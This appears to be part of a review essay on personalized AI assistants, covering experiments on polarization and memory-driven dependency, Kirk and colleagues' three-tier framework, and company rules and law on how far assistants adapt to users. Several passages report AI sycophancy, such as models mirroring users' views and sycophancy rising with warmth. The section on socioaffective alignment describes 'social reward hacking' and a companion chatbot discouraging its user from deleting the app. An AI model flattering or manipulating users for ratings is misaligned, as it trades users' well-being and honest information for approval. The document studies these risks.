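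A third trial used personalization itself. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) asked 1,265 people to rate how strongly they believed true and false political statements. Everyone then saw three responses and could revise their rating. In one group, all three came from other participants. In the other, one came from a bot that had the correct answer and presented it in a style and with news sources that the system predicted the person would like. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.1 without it. This shows that an assistant can personalize how it presents facts without changing them. The experiment did not include an accurate bot without personalization, so it can't show whether personalization helped.

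These trials don't contradict the echo-chamber prediction, because they tested bots instructed to argue back rather than assistants that adapt to please users. The researchers chose whether the bot should steer people toward the midpoint, the opposing case or the truth, while a sycophantic assistant reinforces the views people already hold. If anything, the trials make the prediction more plausible, because they show that a short conversation can change political opinions.

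Walter's participants learned more from the depolarizing bot than from the validating one, but they enjoyed it less and trusted it less. So a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings would probably end up with something closer to the validating bot.

### Has society become more polarized?

Evidence about whole populations is scarce. Wang, Durai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analyzed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal-leaning authors began to post more liberal comments, and conservative-leaning authors more conservative ones. After several checks, the researchers consider it unlikely that the 2022 US midterm elections or a general trend on the platform explains the change.

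Hostility and toxicity fell, however, so ideological and affective polarization, which Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy does not separate, moved in opposite directions.

The Reddit result does not show that personalization divided people. According to Wang and colleagues, the shift came from comments people wrote with a language model's help, which tended to echo the post they were replying to. This sycophancy towards a text doesn't require memory or any knowledge of the user, and ChatGPT had no memory when it came out. What people posted may also differ from what they believe.

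The number of people exposed still limits any effect on elections. In a September 2026 survey cited in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, 11% of registered US voters said they used AI chatbots for election information. That figure doesn't count people who pick up political ideas from an assistant while asking about something else.

Much of the argument that personalized AI could harm society rests on an analogy with social media, and experiments on social media feeds support only part of it. In the closest test of the filter bubble, published in *Nature* in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content that about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third during the 2020 US election. This had no measurable effect on how extreme the users' views were or how they felt about the other side.

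A later experiment on X did find an effect, but it tested a different change to the feed. For ten days before the 2024 US election, researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of more than 1,200 volunteers, moving posts up or down if they expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer of these posts felt two to three degrees warmer towards their opponents on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt colder. According to Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, one of the researchers compared the difference to three years of average change in the United States.

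The experiments differ in platform, length and year, so they can't settle what makes a feed polarizing. But the one that changed how much agreement people saw found no effect, while the one that changed how much hostility they saw did. The main risk with personalized assistants is more agreement, which the feed experiments suggest is less dangerous than more hostility. The fall in hostility on Reddit is consistent with this. However, an assistant's agreement may be more persuasive than a like-minded post, because the assistant responds directly to the user's own reasoning and can supply new arguments for it.

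### Does memory make people dependent?

Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy also warns of dependency and anthropomorphism. Kirk and a partly different team tested for both in a randomized trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About half, chosen at random, got a model with memory. After each of their sessions, GPT-4o summarized facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and any advice they had received, and the system added these summaries to later prompts.

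The researchers also varied how strongly the model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. They added a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity to make its replies warmer and more personal, or subtracted it to make them colder. Some participants discussed emotional topics and others debated UK policy.

People noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, people whose AI had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI did not. Memory changed little else, and where it did have an effect, the model's warmth had a much larger one.

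| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Effect of memory | Effect of a warm model compared with a cold one |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | not significant | +7.4 |
| The AI is likeable | not significant | +5.4 |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +4.5 | +11.0 |

Memory made no difference to emotional or social health. The two significant effects in the table are small, but both are in the direction the taxonomy predicts for anthropomorphism.

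The evidence of dependency comes from comparing warm models with cold ones. People who talked to a warm model were sadder when the week's conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their health did not improve. The researchers also looked for people who came to like the AI less over the month while growing sadder at each parting, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern.

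Warmth may also explain why memory had so little effect. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a cold one. In separate benchmark tests, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. A warm tone may therefore produce some of the harms that the taxonomy attributes to personalization, even if the assistant has no information about its user.

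The trial tested memory, not tailoring the model's values to the user. Both groups talked to the same model, and the summaries gave it information to recall without changing its outlook to match the user's. In the political conversations, it always argued for the policy under discussion, with or without memory and whatever the participant thought.

The researchers measured political attitudes by asking participants in the policy debates to rate their support for the policy before and after each conversation, but the paper does not report the results. The researchers also reserved the results of separate persuasion tasks, on moral dilemmas and charitable donations, for another manuscript. Because the model took a fixed side, the policy ratings could show whether it persuaded people, but not whether an assistant that mirrors its users strengthens their existing views.

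The participants were also paid to attend fixed sessions, so the trial can't show whether memory makes people use an assistant more often. An average over the general population can also hide severe harm to a few people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) mentions an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users, which found high rates of sycophantic messages. The analysis included only people who had already been harmed, so it can't show how often sycophancy leads to harm, or whether memory makes it more likely.

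## Who should decide how far an assistant adapts to its user?

Kirk and colleagues split the decision among the law, companies and users. The law forbids some behavior for everyone, companies may add their own limits, and users can personalize the assistant within those limits.

### The three tiers

In the 2023 preprint, Kirk and colleagues assign duties to three parties. The model provider supplies a language model, often to other companies. The application provider builds the product that people use, and the end-user chats with it. OpenAI is both the model provider and the application provider for ChatGPT, but a bank's assistant may run on another company's model.

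| Tier | What belongs in it | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Output that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | The model provider must block it |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | Whatever a company chooses to forbid or insist on | The model provider or the application provider |
| Three: tailored requirements | The kind of answers the user wants | The end-user |

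Restrictions are things the assistant must not do, such as writing hate speech, and requirements are things it must do, such as following a company's style guide or presenting several viewpoints on a contested topic. No tier can override the one above it. The assistant should mostly refuse requests that break a Tier One rule, while a warning or an offer of support may be enough for a Tier Two rule.

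In the 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues draw the tiers as overlapping areas and add the limits of the technology. In symbols, let $C$ be everything a model is capable of, $L$ what the law permits, and $M$ and $A$ what the model provider and the application provider permit. The user can then choose from

$$Z = C\cap L\cap M\cap A$$

Each additional party can only make $Z$ smaller. The model provider has more influence than the application provider, because its limits apply to every product built on the model. The preprint compares this influence to that of app stores and hosting services, which can discipline a social media site by refusing to carry it.

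Kirk and colleagues expect companies to set different limits. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, and another might permit only centrist positions.

### A user who wants only one side

Suppose a user in Britain wants an assistant that always argues for legalizing cannabis. Arguing for a change in drug law is legal there, so nothing in Tier One prevents this. Tier One could prevent it in a country that bans the promotion of drugs.

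At Tier Two, the answer depends on the companies. The preprint gives cannabis legalization as an example of a topic on which a company might require several viewpoints. If the model provider requires them, the user will always get the case against legalization as well. If it doesn't, the application provider decides. The provider of a school homework helper might require both sides, while the provider of a writing tool for campaigners might not.

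The user gets a one-sided assistant only if neither company objects. If either does, the user can still choose how long and how technical the answers are.

The case is harder if the user never asks for a one-sided assistant. Suppose the assistant remembers a joke about smoking and a complaint about the police, and starts to favor legalization whenever drug policy comes up. Tier Three, which lets users decide their own preferences, seems to rule this out, but Kirk and colleagues' definition of personalized alignment includes adaptation to inferred traits. The tiers determine which answers a user may have, but not how an assistant may learn what the user wants. This is a serious gap, since the models in the sycophancy experiments often mirrored people who had not asked them to.

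### Mill, Kant, Rawls, and Sandel with Habermas

The 2024 article covers the philosophical grounds in a single sentence and leaves the details to future work. It suggests how several philosophers might limit a right to personalize:

- John Stuart Mill might allow any personalization that does not harm other people.
- Immanuel Kant might allow it for the sake of the user's autonomy, if everyone could act on the same principle without contradiction and nobody's dignity suffered.
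- John Rawls might defend a right to have one's politics represented in a model's answers, as long as society stays stable.
- Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas, taken together, might require personal choices to strengthen the common good.

These principles give different answers in the cannabis case. Under Mill's, anyone who wants to forbid the one-sided assistant has to show that it harms others. That is hard to show for polarization, because no single user's assistant causes it. Mill also argued in *On Liberty* that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that, so he might have permitted the assistant but advised against using it. Sandel and Habermas would ask more of the user, because a harmless assistant can still contribute nothing to public debate.

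The tiers are closest to Mill's view, since users may do whatever nobody has forbidden. But Mill would have required a reason for each restriction, whereas a company can impose a Tier Two limit to protect its profits.

### What companies and the law allow in 2026

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, and revised it in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, has a similar order, with Anthropic first, then the "operators" who build products on Claude, then users.

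| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for everyone | Root-level rules, which only the Model Spec can set | Hard constraints, such as never helping to make biological weapons |
| Open to businesses | Directing their applications within OpenAI's boundaries | Changing Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits |
| Open to users | Overriding user-level principles and guidelines | Changing defaults where Anthropic and the operator allow it |
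| Political opinion | An objective point of view by default (February 2025 version) | Balanced information and neutral terms by default, without volunteering opinions |

Both sets of rules resemble the three tiers. One difference is that each company writes its own top layer, which overlaps with the law but also includes the company's own choices. Kirk and colleagues would put those choices in Tier Two.

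The other difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic give users more freedom. In Kirk and colleagues' scheme, a user can't override a company's limit, but much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have written is defaults, which apply only until someone changes them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can override the Model Spec's user-level principles by saying so, and that what the context implies can override weaker guidelines.

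According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version made the objective point of view a user-level default. Under those rules, the cannabis user could have asked for an advocate and got one. A separate rule barred the model from helping with targeted political manipulation, so a campaign could not have used it to manipulate individual voters. Mowshowitz considers the October 2026 version similar to its predecessor in both philosophy and practice.

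Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Anthropic also asks Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing opposing views well enough that people who hold them would recognize them as their own. Claude can therefore make the case for legalization when a user asks for it, but should not volunteer it because it has guessed the user's politics.

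OpenAI's new Model Spec also has a section on how the model should use memories and past conversations to infer what a user wants. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should adapt to the user's history without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of the request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. Doing this silently makes answers smoother, but users are then less likely to notice that the assistant has adapted an answer to them.

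European law limits personalization partly by restricting the data companies can use. The General Data Protection Regulation bars them from processing data that reveal someone's political opinions, religion or health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this rule also covers data that reveal such things indirectly, so it could apply to an assistant's memory note that implies a user's political views. The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans manipulative AI techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability where significant harm is likely. Neither law settles whether an assistant may take an adult user's side in politics if the user consents.

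In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order allows partisan judgments that a user prompts, and it covers government purchases, not the assistants the public uses.

### Objections to the tiers

Kirk and colleagues' middle tier leaves many decisions to the developers whose power they criticize. OpenAI's latest revision, for example, moved a rule on controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's actions from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but the decision was OpenAI's alone. Mowshowitz also points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not specified who must approve changes to the constitution.

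The best reply is that companies compete. A user who dislikes one provider's limits can go to another, so users can choose anything that at least one provider allows. Published rules also let outsiders compare versions and object, as Mowshowitz did. But competition works less well as assistants become more personal, because leaving one means giving up what it has learned about the user. Switching also doesn't help if all the large providers adopt the same limit.

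Kirk and colleagues also concede that they don't specify what belongs in each tier beyond content that is already illegal. They compare the problem to early drafts of Britain's Online Safety Bill, which separated illegal content from content that was "legal but harmful". The government dropped the second category for adults before the bill became law, which suggests that it is hard to define.

In their defense, a framework for many countries cannot contain one list, and knowing who must decide is useful even before they have decided. Still, the omission affects the most disputed cases. The preprint suggests that models might express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Many countries allow people to express fascist beliefs, so a company there would have to draw that line itself, and the framework contains no principle for doing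 so.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, make enforcement harder. Someone who runs such a model becomes their own provider, which removes $M$ and $A$ from the formula and leaves nobody in between to enforce $L$. The preprint mentions Meta's LLaMA as a model that people with enough skill and computing power could adapt and host themselves. The law still applies to what they publish, and websites and app stores can refuse to distribute it. Most people use ready-made products, so the tiers could still cover them. But the tiers offer little protection against a determined propagandist, or against users who build their own echo chamber in private.

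### When the assistant changes what its user wants

The tiers protect other people from a user's choices, and they protect users mainly by letting them choose. This protects users only if their preferences are a good guide to their interests. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that preferences are such a guide.

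Developers usually treat a person's preferences as stable and as independent of the AI. In a long relationship with an assistant, they are neither. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the user's preferences at time $t$, $y_t$ for the assistant's answer, and $r$ for the user's rating. A system that aims for high ratings over many conversations tries to maximize

$$\sum_{t} r(y_t;\theta_t),\qquad\text{where}\quad \theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,y_t)$$

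The system can raise its ratings by giving answers that suit the user better. Because its answers affect $\theta$, it can also raise them by making the user easier to please. Kirk and colleagues call one version of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to get good ratings, longer chats or more personal information at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Neither the developer nor the user has to intend it. Examples include flattery and a companion app's chatbot discouraging its user from deleting the app.

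Personalization makes an assistant seem more like a partner in a relationship. The assistant remembers earlier conversations, it and the user respond to each other, and a replacement would lack that history. People tend to take more advice from those they feel close to.

Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI while accounting for how it and its user influence each other. Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, each linked to a psychological need. For competence, the dilemma is whether an assistant should give people what they want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit. For autonomy, it is how to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. For relatedness, the need to feel connected to others, it is how to weigh the comfort of an AI companion against the risk that it displaces human relationships.

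The paper is a conceptual argument rather than an experiment. In the later four-week trial, warmth affected users more than memory did, so the emotional part of the argument has better support than the part about personalization. In PRISM, people's stated preferences were only weakly linked to their ratings, so a system that maximizes ratings may miss what the same people say they want.

The obvious objection to letting an assistant ignore what users want for their own good is that it is paternalistic. Somebody would have to decide what is good for them, and in practice that would be a company. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec addresses this problem. It says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users, but that one that privately decides what they "really" want undermines their agency. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it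 should not treat its guess about their later opinion as their decision.

Kirk and colleagues' proposals are mostly compatible with this. They suggest obstacles that discourage people from relying on AI for everything, and tools that help users notice patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse. A California law that took effect in January 2026 introduced one such obstacle by requiring companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. These measures don't fit easily into the three tiers, which cover what an assistant may produce but not how months of use affect a person.

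### Rival answers

The tiers determine who may choose an assistant's behavior on contested questions, but not what they should choose. One option is to give everyone the same even-handed treatment. Anthropic comes closest to this in politics, and Fortune reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness in the company's own evaluation. The advantage is that a liberal and a conservative who ask about cannabis get roughly the same facts and arguments. But this option gives up value personalization, even for people who would like advice that starts from their own religion or ethics. Someone also has to decide which questions are contested and which views deserve space. And because Anthropic has trained Claude not to push users to challenge their perspectives, its approach loses some of the depolarizing effect that researchers found with chatbots that argued back.

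In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues propose three ways for models to reflect the variety of views people hold. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers at once. A "steerably pluralistic" model can take on a particular perspective on request. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 60% of that population favored a policy, about 60% of the model's answers would too.

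Each version has drawbacks. Presenting every reasonable view makes answers longer, and somebody has to define "reasonable". Steering brings back the risk of an echo chamber if users always choose their own side. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, but an individual who wants advice would get an answer that depends partly on chance. The assistant would also repeat common mistakes as often as people make them.

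Others would let the public set the norms. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. A system by Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind, discussed in the preprint, handles one question at a time. It learns to predict how much each person would like a given statement, and uses those predictions to find one the whole group can accept.

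Public participation gives the rules a legitimacy that a company's staff cannot provide, but individuals give up control. A minority can be outvoted, and rules set by Americans may not suit users in India. Agreement also tends to be weakest where the rules matter most for personalization. When OpenAI compared people's judgments of answers with rankings that a model had derived from the Model Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time, but the disagreements were concentrated in subjects such as political and sexual content. PRISM also found limited agreement, since no model was the first choice of a majority.

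Giving users wide choice over how an assistant behaves avoids the need for them to agree. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the aim of maximizing users' autonomy and their ability to customize the assistant, as far as is safe and feasible. But users then lose a common starting point for public debate, and they have to notice for themselves when an assistant is only telling them what they want to hear. This approach also works best for people who know what to ask for, while everyone else mostly gets a company's defaults.

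These answers can be combined. OpenAI and Anthropic both start from a balanced default and let users ask for one side, so users share a starting point but can still have an assistant argue for their view. This works only if the assistant departs from the default when the user asks, and not because its memory suggests that the user would like it to.
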